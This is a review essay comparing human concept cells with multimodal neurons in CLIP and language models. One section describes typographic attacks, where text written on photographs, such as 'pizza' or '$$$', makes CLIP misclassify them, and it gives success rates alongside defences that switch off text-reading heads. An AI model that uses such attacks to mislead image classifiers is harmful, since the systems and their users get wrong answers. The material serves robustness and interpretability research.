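Quian Quiroga and colleagues then tested whether a unit responded to a person or only to a particular picture. They gave each unit a score that is, in effect, the probability that a random picture of the person produces more spikes than a random picture of anything else. The score is 0.5 for a unit that responds indiscriminately and 1 for a perfect detector. They called a unit invariant if its score was higher than its scores for 99 random sets of pictures, and 51 of the 132 units met this criterion. One unit scored 1.00 for seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston among 87 pictures,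 though it did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt.

A unit in another patient's hippocampus scored 0.99 for the actress Halle Berry. It responded to photographs of her, a drawing of her and the letters "Halle Berry", but not to other drawings. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. The Catwoman pictures are a good discriminant test because they check a character closely associated with Berry as well as unrelated people.

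A third example suggests that these responses can depend on what the patient believes a picture shows. A multi-unit responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House and the words "Sydney Opera", but also to photographs of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. The response to the temple may instead reflect the visual similarity between the two buildings.

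Few units responded to both pictures and a name, as the Halle Berry unit did. The researchers showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units (6.1 per cent) responded selectively to both a person or object and its name. Some of the eight may be multi-units, which combine signals from several neurons, so one neuron could have responded to the face and a neighbouring one to the name. The patients read the names on a screen, so the names and pictures were both visual input, as in the test of CLIP's "Spider-Man" neuron.

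### Adding spoken names

Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added sound in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients and presented each person or object in three pictures, as a printed name and as a spoken name. A neuron in one patient's hippocampus responded to all five presentations of the television host Oprah Winfrey. A neuron in another patient did the same for Saddam Hussein. It responded to no other pictures, texts or sounds, according to a passage from the 2009 paper quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*.

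Spoken names make the methods more independent in Campbell and Fiske's sense, since a voice and a photograph share no physical properties and enter the brain by different routes. The 2009 study also found that invariance across the senses increased along the hierarchy of areas within the medial temporal lobe, as one would expect if the brain gradually combines separate streams of information. Some of the responses were new, since five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier.

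In later recordings, described in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues presented each stimulus 30 times instead of six. Of 450 units, 35 responded, including one in the hippocampus that fired about four times as fast as usual for every form in which the actor Jackie Chan was presented. Rey and colleagues argue that these neurons tend not to represent sensory features, particularly within one sense, and that other parts of the cortex supply the sensory detail of a memory. On this view, a cell for Jackie Chan carries little information about which photograph of him the patient saw.

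### Why these are probably not grandmother cells

Newspapers quickly suggested that the brain has one cell per person. Neuroscientists call such a cell a "grandmother cell", a term from a comic story the scientist Jerry Lettvin told his students around 1969. The extreme version of the theory holds that only one neuron represents a person's grandmother. A weaker version allows many neurons, as long as each responds only to her.

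Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found either kind. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The researchers had also tested only a tiny sample of the things a patient could recognise. If each neuron responded to just one thing, they reasoned, half an hour of photographs should almost never include that thing, yet they had found pictures that made the neurons respond.

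A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that a patient can recognise 10,000 things, that each neuron responds to exactly one of them, and that a session tests 42 units on pictures of 88 different things. The expected number of responsive units is then

$$42 \times \frac{88}{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

or about one in every three sessions. The real sessions averaged about eight. Researchers tended to choose people and places that the patient knew well, which improves the odds, but it would have to improve them about twentyfold.

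Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made a proper estimate from 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They wanted to know the sparseness *a*, the fraction of all recognisable things to which a neuron responds. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand, and a neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, then Bayes' rule gives the probability density

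$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

whose average is (*s* + 1)/(*S* + 2). A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 therefore has an expected sparseness of 2/102, or about 2 per cent. Out of 10,000 things, that would be nearly 200, even though the neuron looked perfectly selective in the experiment.

This figure is too high for a typical neuron because it leaves out the neurons recorded at the same time that responded to nothing. Waydo and colleagues extended the method to whole sessions and got an average of 0.54 per cent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The region has about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate some five million.

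The true figure could be lower than this estimate, because many neurons near an electrode never fire during a session and familiar pictures produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. It could also be higher, because some silent neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons raises the estimate to 0.9 per cent. The model also assumes that all neurons are equally sparse, but it predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, twice as many as the researchers found. This mismatch suggests that some neurons respond to many things and others to very few.

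Waydo and colleagues also raise the possibility that these neurons signal how recent or familiar something is. A neuron might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking. Millions of neurons would still respond to each picture, but "a cell for Halle Berry" would be assigned to her only temporarily.

Some theorists still defend the grandmother cell theory, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites the Winfrey and Hussein neurons as evidence for it. But the Winfrey neuron also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, characters in *Star Wars*. No result could count against the theory if researchers may broaden a neuron's label after every unexpected response, for example by calling this one a grandmother cell for "Jedi".

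The estimate of 50 to 150 things does not show what those things have in common. The examples mostly suggest that they are related, in which case these neurons may represent a topic or a web of associations. If they are unrelated, the neurons are polysemantic in much the same way as many artificial ones.

### Concept or association?

The Jennifer Aniston unit responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Another neuron in the 2009 study responded to the Sydney Opera House, the Baha'i Temple, the White House and the World Trade Center. These responses could mean that the neurons respond to things the patient has learned to associate with each other.

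In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (2015), Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried created such connections deliberately. For each of 14 patients, they looked for a neuron that responded to a picture of a person but not to a picture of a landmark, or the reverse. They then made a composite image showing that person in front of that landmark, and the patient learned which person went with which landmark. Finally, they showed the patient the original pictures separately again.

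One neuron in the hippocampus fired strongly for a member of the patient's family. It fired 3.6 spikes a second for the Eiffel Tower, no faster than its baseline. After the patient had seen the composite image once, the neuron's rate for the tower alone rose to 7.6 spikes a second, compared with 9.4 for the relative. Its average response to the other landmarks fell slightly.

Of the 51 units that responded to one picture of a pair at the start, 21 (41 per cent) began to respond selectively to the other, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Patients typically learned a pair within two or three trials, and the neurons' responses changed at about the same time. Ison and colleagues tried to use the activity of these 21 units to identify which picture of a pair a patient was seeing. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before learning to 56 per cent afterwards, not far above chance.

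Someone who first tested the neuron after this experiment could easily conclude, wrongly, that it represents a family holiday in Paris, because it responds to both the relative and the tower. Ison and colleagues used only pictures in these tests, but the same difficulty applies to names. A person's name doesn't resemble their face, so the patient must have learned that the two go together. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested in 2005 that invariant responses probably come from experiencing different pictures and words in association with the same person. A response to both a name and a face therefore shows that the brain has linked them, but not whether it has learned that the name belongs to that person or only that the two often appear together.

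The strength of the response often doesn't help either. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* examined neurons that responded to several things, usually related ones, and found that most of these neurons fired in the same way for each thing. Timing is a little more informative. In 13 of Ison and colleagues' 21 units, the new response began about as quickly as the old one. In the other eight it began later, as it would if the tower reminded the patient of the relative and the neuron responded to the memory. Similarly, a neuron might respond to a written name because the patient pictures the face.

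Quian Quiroga replies that association is part of what concept cells do. To remember a meeting in a café, the brain must connect a person with a place. If one group of neurons represents the person and another represents the place, the brain can connect them by letting the groups overlap, so that some neurons respond to both. The response to the Eiffel Tower would then reflect a new memory, and would be no more of a mistake than the response to the relative.

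This reply is plausible for a region that specialises in memory, and the experiment supports it because the new responses were specific to the paired picture. However, it implies that a group of neurons represents the concept, rather than a single cell. One neuron's firing may narrow down what a patient is thinking about, but other neurons have to distinguish the relative from the tower. Researchers could also use the reply to explain away any unexpected response as an unidentified association. Catwoman pictures and experimentally created pairs avoid this problem because the researchers know beforehand which things are connected.

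### Smells, tasks and memory

Newer experiments have extended the comparison to smell. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded 2,416 neurons in 17 patients who sniffed 15 odours and an odourless control, eight times each. About 40 per cent of neurons in the piriform cortex, a primary area for smell, changed their firing depending on the odour, as did 20 per cent in the amygdala and 12 per cent in the hippocampus. Chance would give 5 per cent.

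Some neurons responded to a smell, a picture and a word for the same thing, such as banana or liquorice. A smell has no letters or shapes, so a detector for the word or for a visual pattern could not explain all three responses. Learned association still could, because people usually see a banana when they smell one. Kehl and colleagues also found that neurons in the piriform cortex, an area for smell, encode pictures of things with a smell. A response to two senses is therefore not by itself evidence that a neuron belongs to a final, abstract stage of processing.

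Donoghue, Cao and Han (2023) found that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe encode different kinds of information in different tasks. One that responds to particular stimuli in a memory test may respond to the order of events in a spatial task. A label such as "Halle Berry" may therefore be accurate only for the task in which researchers tested the neuron. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* is somewhat reassuring because it reports that largely separate neurons represent a picture and the question the patient is answering about it, and that only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of the two.

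There is less evidence about what the brain uses these cells for. Damage to parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides does not usually impair perception of pictures, so the Halle Berry unit was probably not necessary for seeing her. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, found that concept cells fired more when patients went on to remember where an item had been than when they forgot. This correlation fits the theory that the cells help form memories, but the researchers did not switch the cells on or off to see whether memory changed.

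### Comparing CLIP with the hippocampus

The discovery of apparently similar neurons in CLIP made it natural to compare the network directly with the brain. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* tests whether CLIP accounts for activity in the human hippocampus better than networks trained only on images or only on text. It uses data from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Across a range of publicly available networks, multimodality was a key factor in how well a network explained the pattern of activity across voxels.

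This suggests that training on both images and text gives a network some of the structure that the hippocampus has. It is weaker evidence about why they are similar, because networks of different types may also differ in size, training data and training objective. It also doesn't show that CLIP has concept cells like those in the brain. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so two systems could match at the voxel level even if neither had a single unit that responded to both a face and a name.

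## Do CLIP's multimodal neurons recognise things or read their names?

Goh and colleagues found single neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to photographs and drawings of a person and to that person's written name, much as concept cells do in the human brain. They also found that sticking a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. A neuron that seems to recognise an object in many forms may therefore do so partly by reading its name.

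### Finding the neurons

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but focused on the mid-sized RN50x4. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every position in a picture. They studied the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons. After this layer, the network only combines the positions into a single vector and compares it with a caption.

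The "text" in these experiments was always words rendered as images, so the experiments did not involve CLIP's text encoder. Goh and colleagues considered agreement between the two encoders less interesting, because CLIP's training directly rewards it.

The researchers used several methods to work out what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron more active, until the image shows what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to several kinds of image tends to produce a confusing blend, so they added a term that pushes the picture towards a theme such as faces, logos or text. They also collected the photographs that activated each neuron most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76 per cent to be interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several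 unrelated things, each of which made sense separately, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent.

These methods mostly show what a neuron responds to most strongly. To study weaker responses, the researchers collected about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees, some of them negatively. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, produced weaker responses, while those of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced negative ones.

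The 90 per cent figure measures how often a very strong response indicates Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces one. The researchers therefore also measured the neuron's response to photographs of 11 public figures giving speeches at microphones, which kept the setting roughly constant. These photographs may still not have fully separated the effect of faces from that of writing, since lecterns and banners often carry names and slogans.

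A neuron's weaker responses can change how we label it. One neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols of East Africa. At medium strength, which is much more common, it seemed to respond mainly to people's ethnicity. Its strongest examples therefore leave out most of what activates it.

### What the neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's Spider-Man neuron with a face neuron in InceptionV1, an older network that learned to classify photographs without captions. The InceptionV1 neuron responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The CLIP neuron responded to costumes, drawings, real spiders and the word "spider" shown in an image, so it generalises over a much wider range of images.

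It is less clear what the Spider-Man neuron generalises to. A tarantula looks little like a man in a red and blue suit, and the two are connected mainly by a name and an emblem. The neuron also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. The Halle Berry unit, by contrast, responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman but not to other people in the role. The Spider-Man neuron would probably fail a comparable test, because it responds to so many things associated with the character.

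*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* describes CLIP's neurons as reminiscent of concept cells, but Goh and colleagues worried that calling them "concept neurons" would encourage people to read too much into them. They preferred to think of each neuron as the visual equivalent of a topic. On this view, a person neuron responds to a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". That description fits the gradual decline from Trump to Pence better than a detector for one man does.

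Some neurons seem to group things by spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. An "angel" neuron also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" because their subjects overlap superficially in one form, such as text, but otherwise diverge. They have not ruled out coincidence, which is more likely in a layer with thousands of neurons. If the groupings are not coincidental, similar spelling can lead a neuron to respond to things that have nothing else in common.

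The same mixture of spelling and meaning appears in the whole layer. Goh and colleagues rendered thousands of words as images, recorded the layer's activations and subtracted the average over all words. Without the subtraction, any two words look alike because both are black letters on a white background. Subtracting the average reduced the similarity of one pair from 0.98 to 0.52. After the subtraction, the closest neighbours of "France" were "French", "Francis" and "Paris", and those of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation" but also "Box" and "Lightbox". In an older system that learned from text alone, the neighbours of "France" were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany".

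CLIP's ability to read also depends heavily on the script. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but the researchers could not find any case of the model connecting a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Instead, the model recognises the script and activates a neuron for the region where it is used. An image of the character 橋 (bridge) would therefore probably activate a neuron for Japan or East Asia rather than one for bridges.

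### When a label overrides the object

Goh and colleagues reasoned that if neurons respond so strongly to writing, handwritten words should be able to fool the model. They call this a typographic attack. In one example, CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5 per cent. After they overlaid the word "pizza" on the photograph in eight places, "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5 per cent and "pizza" reached 83.7 per cent.

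To measure how often this works, they added text at eight fixed positions to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations then assigned each picture to an ImageNet category. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer to the intended wrong category.

| Overlaid text | Intended wrong answer | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
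|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Three of these texts are not the name of the category. The researchers found them by searching for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular writing. "Meow" is a sound, and a row of dollar signs neither names nor depicts a pig. The attacks therefore exploit the neurons' broad associations as well as the model's ability to read names. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) describes CLIP as more sensitive to text than to texture, whereas an ordinary image classifier is sensitive to texture.

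A neuron that tracked the presence of pizza should not respond to a picture that contains the word "pizza" but no pizza. The attacks are therefore evidence against describing a neuron that precisely, although they test the model's answer, which depends on many neurons. They don't show that the neurons are malfunctioning. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, and a picture with "pizza" written across it eight times probably has a caption that mentions pizza. A neuron that tracks what a caption is likely to be about should respond to the lettering.

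Similarly, the Halle Berry unit in a human patient responded to her name on a screen without a picture of her, and nobody thinks this response was a mistake. The patient could presumably still tell a name from a face, because other neurons carried that information. Whether CLIP confuses words with things therefore depends on what the rest of the network represents as well as on the single neuron.

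### One concept or two detectors?

A neuron that responds to spiders and to the word "spider" could have come about in two ways. The network might recognise the letters and the animal separately, then use both to activate a representation of spiders. Or the neuron might add the output of a word detector to that of an object detector, with nothing else connecting the two.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest why training would connect a written word with the thing it names. Text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names, so a network that learns from photographs rarely has to separate them. A jar of peas usually has "peas" written on it, and either the word or the vegetable is enough to predict the caption.

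Captions could create the same connection without any such photographs. If one picture shows a spider and another shows only the word, both are likely to have "spider" in their captions, and training will move both towards the same text vector. Goh and colleagues found fairly similar neurons in an experimental version of CLIP trained with a language-modelling objective instead of the matching objective, so the matching objective doesn't seem to be essential. The neurons could come from labels in photographs, from captions or from both.

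Materzyńska and colleagues first tested whether CLIP's image encoder places a written word near images of the thing it names. They used only the image encoder, a transformer, from the CLIP model ViT-B/32. They matched each photograph to the most similar image among pictures of the category names, such as the word "playground" on a white background. The match was correct for 15.58 per cent of photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, and for 10.58 per cent in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Guessing would be right about 0.27 and 0.1 per cent of the time, respectively.

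The image encoder therefore connects rendered words with their meanings, since an encoder that only read words could not produce this result. But this connection is much weaker than the one between pictures and typed names. When the same model compared photographs with typed names through its text encoder, it chose the right name for 37.25 per cent of photographs in Places365 and 56.72 per cent in ImageNet. The correct rendered word was usually not the closest match to the photograph.

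They then tested whether CLIP needs to know a word's meaning to read it. They rendered 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters as images, and had CLIP match each image with the same string in typed form. For the random strings, CLIP found the right text for an image 61.77 per cent of the time and the right image for a text 79.19 per cent of the time. Each search had 20,000 candidates, so CLIP must be able to recognise sequences of letters it has probably never seen before. It did better on real words, at 76.38 and 91.46 per cent, which suggests that familiarity or meaning helps, though most of the ability remains without either.

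### Separating spelling from sight

If CLIP can read nonsense, its output may represent spelling separately from meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues looked for this separation in CLIP's final embedding, which has 512 dimensions. They trained a matrix W to map the embedding into a smaller space, using photographs, rendered strings, and photographs with strings written on them. A penalty kept W close to orthogonal, so it could rotate the space and discard directions but not stretch some directions relative to others.

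One version of W was trained to match images by the text written on them, and it worked best with only 64 dimensions. It matched rendered words to their typed forms 92 per cent of the time, up from 76 per cent, while object recognition fell from 57 to 0.2 per cent. On a separate collection of photographed words, the 64 dimensions were 64.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.4 per cent for the full embedding, so most of CLIP's spelling ability fits into an eighth as many dimensions.

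Another version of the projection, with 256 dimensions, was trained to ignore writing. It reduced word matching to 1.4 per cent for real words and 0.1 per cent for nonsense strings, but kept object recognition at 50 per cent. The researchers also took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading handwritten labels. CLIP identified the object correctly in 49.4 per cent of them without the projection and 77.2 per cent with it. The separation isn't perfect, since pictures generated with the projection still contained some letter-like textures.

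These results show that CLIP's output preserves a lot of information about whether it came from a written word or an object. If CLIP represented the two identically, no projection could remove one and keep the other. But the results don't establish that the Spider-Man neuron is also two detectors joined together.

Suppose a network describes each picture with three numbers, one each for letters, appearance and meaning. A "concept" neuron responds only to the meaning number. A "two-detector" neuron adds a third of the letters number to a third of the appearance number.

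| Input | Letters | Appearance | Meaning | Concept neuron | Two-detector neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered word "spider" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph of a spider | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rendered word, letters value set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two neurons respond identically to the word and the photograph. The network's three numbers are the same whichever neuron it contains, so a researcher could find a "spelling" direction and remove it in either case. The word and the photograph have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, which would explain why a photograph's closest match is often not its own name. A researcher can tell the neurons apart only by removing the letters value and then checking the neuron itself.

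The projections cannot test this for the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied, because they act on the final embedding, which comes after the neurons, and because Materzyńska and colleagues used a different model. With the spelling gone, real words still matched about 15 times as often as nonsense strings, which is a slight hint that some meaning survives. But both rates were very low, and real words were easier to match from the start.

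### The parts of CLIP that read

A better test would remove the word-reading process inside the network, before it affects the final embedding. Recent studies have found much of this process in the attention heads of CLIP models with transformer image encoders. An attention head copies information from selected positions in the image to another position. These models collect information about the whole picture in an extra vector, the class token, which they use to compare the picture with captions.

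In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong category name on each photograph in a set from ImageNet. They then trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the written name from the class token at each layer. Accuracy rose gradually for the object. For the written name, it was low in the early layers, then rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99 per cent by the end.

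The rise came just after layers with heads that attend strongly to text. Hufe and colleagues ranked all the heads by how much of their attention went to a region with added writing. Working down the list, they switched off each head's contribution to the class token if this made the model more resistant to misleading words. In the smallest model, they selected 8 of 144 heads. Across five models, switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on the mislabelled ImageNet photographs by up to 22 percentage points and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary ones. It also lowered word recognition by 8 to 30 points.

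Object recognition suffered little, partly because of how the heads were chosen. The search stopped if switching off another head would reduce ordinary accuracy by a full point, so it could only select heads that object recognition can largely do without, and would miss any that were important for both reading and seeing. Still, the benefits carried over to other collections of photographs, including those of Materzyńska and colleagues, where the smallest model improved from 54 to 85 per cent. With the selected heads switched off, the largest model could still identify 54 per cent of the words in one test, so writing must also reach the class token by other routes.

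Supposedly text-free photographs can also contain text. The activity of one of the text heads on ordinary ImageNet pictures had two peaks, and the pictures in the higher peak contained watermarks or copyright notices. A neuron's response to photographs of an object may therefore be partly a response to text, even if nobody deliberately added a label.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, studied what these heads represent by training a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, with a separate encoder for each attention head. They found two kinds of latent. Some responded to pictures that looked alike, such as pictures of mallards. Others responded to pictures that had only similar writing in common. One of these grouped "Tamron" with "Tabor", which are close in spelling but not in meaning. Heads tended to contain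 mostly one kind, although many had a mix.

Liu and colleagues replaced the words in their test pictures with scrambled letter shapes. The heads' ranking by text sensitivity stayed almost the same in ViT-B/16, with a correlation of 0.978, and similar in the larger ViT-H/14, at 0.794. Their method therefore finds heads that respond to writing whether or not it is readable. Many latents inside these heads are more specific. In a test with 100 different words across the pictures, 69 per cent of the text latents in one late layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word in at least five of their ten strongest examples.

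The choice of heads seems to matter. Switching off the selected heads improved accuracy on mislabelled pictures by 13 to 23 points, depending on the model, while switching off equally large random sets from the same late layers changed it by −5 to +8 points on average. In the largest model, however, switching off the best of 20 random sets improved accuracy almost as much as switching off the selected one.

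The effect is much smaller in vision-language models that answer questions. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, the same team (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) switched off text-reading heads in the image encoders of several such models, then asked the models about objects in pictures with misleading text. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 71.7 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2 to 49.8 per cent in a version of Gemma 3, but hardly changed in InternVL3.5-14B. In their study of latents, Liu and colleagues found that switching off random heads in Gemma 3 worked about as well, except on the hardest questions. A clean separation in CLIP may therefore not extend to the models that now use similar encoders.

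In the language-model half of such systems, the heads that read words also name objects. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models transcribe words overlaid on photographs, and ranked the heads by how strongly their output favoured the correct word. Replacing the output of the top 10 per cent with its average left the models unable to do the task. The researchers then forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to different parts of a picture. The model produced "bike" when they attended to the word "bike", and "feathers" when they attended to a bird's wing.

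This doesn't contradict the results for CLIP, because Feucht and colleagues studied heads that turn the image encoder's output into words. Both sets of results are compatible with a system that processes letters separately at first and later uses the same heads to name written words and objects. However, the search criteria may exaggerate the contrast between these stages, since Feucht and colleagues chose heads that produced the right word, while Hufe and colleagues looked for heads that could be removed with little harm to object recognition.

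### How much the 2021 result supports

The easiest claim to accept is that these neurons belong to the model. Goh and colleagues also found individual neurons easier to interpret than random directions, so the neurons are not just an arbitrary way of dividing up the layer. But which concepts get their own neuron depends partly on chance. Every CLIP model they examined had neurons for Donald Trump and Australia, but only some had one for the United Kingdom. A model can also have a concept without a dedicated neuron for it. OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron, although CLIP often recognised photographs of the city and sometimes the neighbourhood.

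There is some support for the claim that CLIP uses a neuron in the same way for words and pictures, mostly because so little happens after this layer. If one ignores how the network combines positions in the image, the score for a picture and a caption is approximately

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbf{x}^{\top}W\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|}$$

where **x** lists the neurons' activations, **t** is the caption's vector and W is a matrix of learned weights. For a given caption, W**t** assigns one weight to each neuron. The Spider-Man neuron therefore has the same weight in the numerator whether a costume or the word "spider" activated it. This is why a written label can count as evidence for an object. Goh and colleagues also checked that neurons affect the score by artificially activating some emotion neurons on a blank image, which raised the score of the corresponding emotion word.

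However, the blank image contained neither a word nor a face, so this check didn't compare the two. Other neurons can also respond to writing and change the final score, and the projections that separate spelling from objects suggest that CLIP's output does contain information about whether writing is present. The shared weight describes only one neuron's contribution to one calculation, and it may not hold in a system like LLaVA, where a language model processes the image encoder's output.

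The evidence is weakest for the claim that a neuron tracks the thing itself. Responses to drawings and words rule out a simple detector for one visual appearance, which was an advance over what researchers had seen in earlier image networks. But the Spider-Man neuron responds to spiders, villains and a secret identity as well as to the hero, and a label can substitute for an object that isn't there. These responses suggest a neuron that tracks whatever a caption about Spider-Man would probably mention more than one that tracks Spider-Man himself. Switching off the word-reading heads while recording individual neurons would show how much of each response depends on reading, but a neuron that kept responding to photographs could still be tracking the topic rather than the person.

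## Do features found in text also respond to pictures in a language model?

The CLIP experiments used images of words. A language model takes words as text, so researchers can find a feature using text alone and then test whether it responds to photographs. Some features do, but most published examples are hand-picked, and how well pictures match text features depends heavily on the layer and the model.

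### Photographs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet without using any images. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In the largest, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. They then ran images through the model and applied the same autoencoders to its activations.

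This test is stricter because the autoencoder was trained only on text, so its training did not reward using one latent for both the bridge's name and its appearance. A label based on text also predicts which photographs should activate the latent, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

The prediction succeeded for the Golden Gate Bridge. Some latents responded strongly to many images regardless of content, so the researchers removed those that were also active on an image of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, the bridge latent had the strongest response to an image of the bridge. If images activated latents at random, the chance of this would be about one in 12 million, so a coincidence is very unlikely, even if the researchers tried thousands of images first.

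For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the bridge latent again ranked first. Three of the next four latents were tied to wording: the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", and "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges. For the image, none of the next three latents was tied to wording. In text, two of them responded to places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers, and the third responded to landmarks and nature trails. The image therefore seems to activate latents about the place more than latents about the words. But the image doesn't show a phone number, so at least some of the response comes from association.

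Two latents for computer security responded to less predictable images. One for unsafe code was active on images of people bypassing security measures. One for backdoors in code was active on images of hidden cameras and audio recorders, jewellery concealing a USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. The advertisements probably contain writing, which could explain the response to them, but a picture of a hidden camera need not contain any. The label "backdoors in code" may be too narrow, and the latent may respond to concealed access of any kind.

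Templeton and colleagues tested the latents' specificity only on text. For each of four latents, they had the model Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored highly, but weaker ones were less specific. For example, the bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The images were "hand curated", mostly from Wikimedia Commons, rather than sampled at random.

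So we don't know what share of the photographs that activate the bridge latent show the bridge, or what share of photographs of the bridge activate it. Even for text, Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous measure of how often the latent responds to mentions of the bridge. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation in each. A similar check for photographs might use 100 of the Golden Gate Bridge, 100 of other suspension bridges and 100 of San Francisco without the bridge. Without such a check, the study shows that latents found in text can respond to matching pictures, but not how often they do.

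### How a model trained on text captions a picture

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers have used open models to study how pictures reach text features. In the clearest case, researchers joined an image network that had never processed text to a language model that had never processed images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues compare this with a question William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke in 1688, which was whether a blind person who suddenly gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. In 2011, researchers found that people who had just had sight-restoring surgery could not, but learned to within days.

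The image network, BEIT, learned from images alone, and the language model, GPT-J, from text alone. A single linear layer connects them, and it was the only part trained when the system learned to write captions. It converts BEIT's vectors for 196 image patches into the kind of vectors GPT-J normally receives for words. Unlike LLaVA's image encoder, BEIT had not learned from captions, so the connection between pictures and words must come from the linear layer or from GPT-J.

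Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the linear layer simply translates each patch into a suitable word. They took the converted vectors for 1,000 photographs and found the five word tokens nearest to each vector. They then used CLIP's measure of similarity between images and text to score how well these words fitted the photograph.

| Text compared with the photograph | Average score |
|---|---|
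| Words nearest to random vectors | 19.22 |
| Words nearest to the converted image vectors | 19.17 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 |
| Nouns from captions written by people | 27.89 |

The words nearest to the image vectors were no better than random ones. The vectors must still contain a lot of information about the photograph, since GPT-J had nothing else to base its caption on, but looking up the nearest words didn't recover it.

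Schwettmann and colleagues therefore looked for the translation inside GPT-J. They took the first noun in each caption and estimated how much each neuron contributed to it:

$$g = Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z}$$

Here *Z* is the neuron's value after the model has processed the image, and *y* is the score the model gives the noun. A neuron gets a high *g* if it is strongly active and a small change in it would noticeably change the noun's score. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and applying the model's output layer to that vector shows which words the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" and is active on the parts of a photograph that show a horse. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

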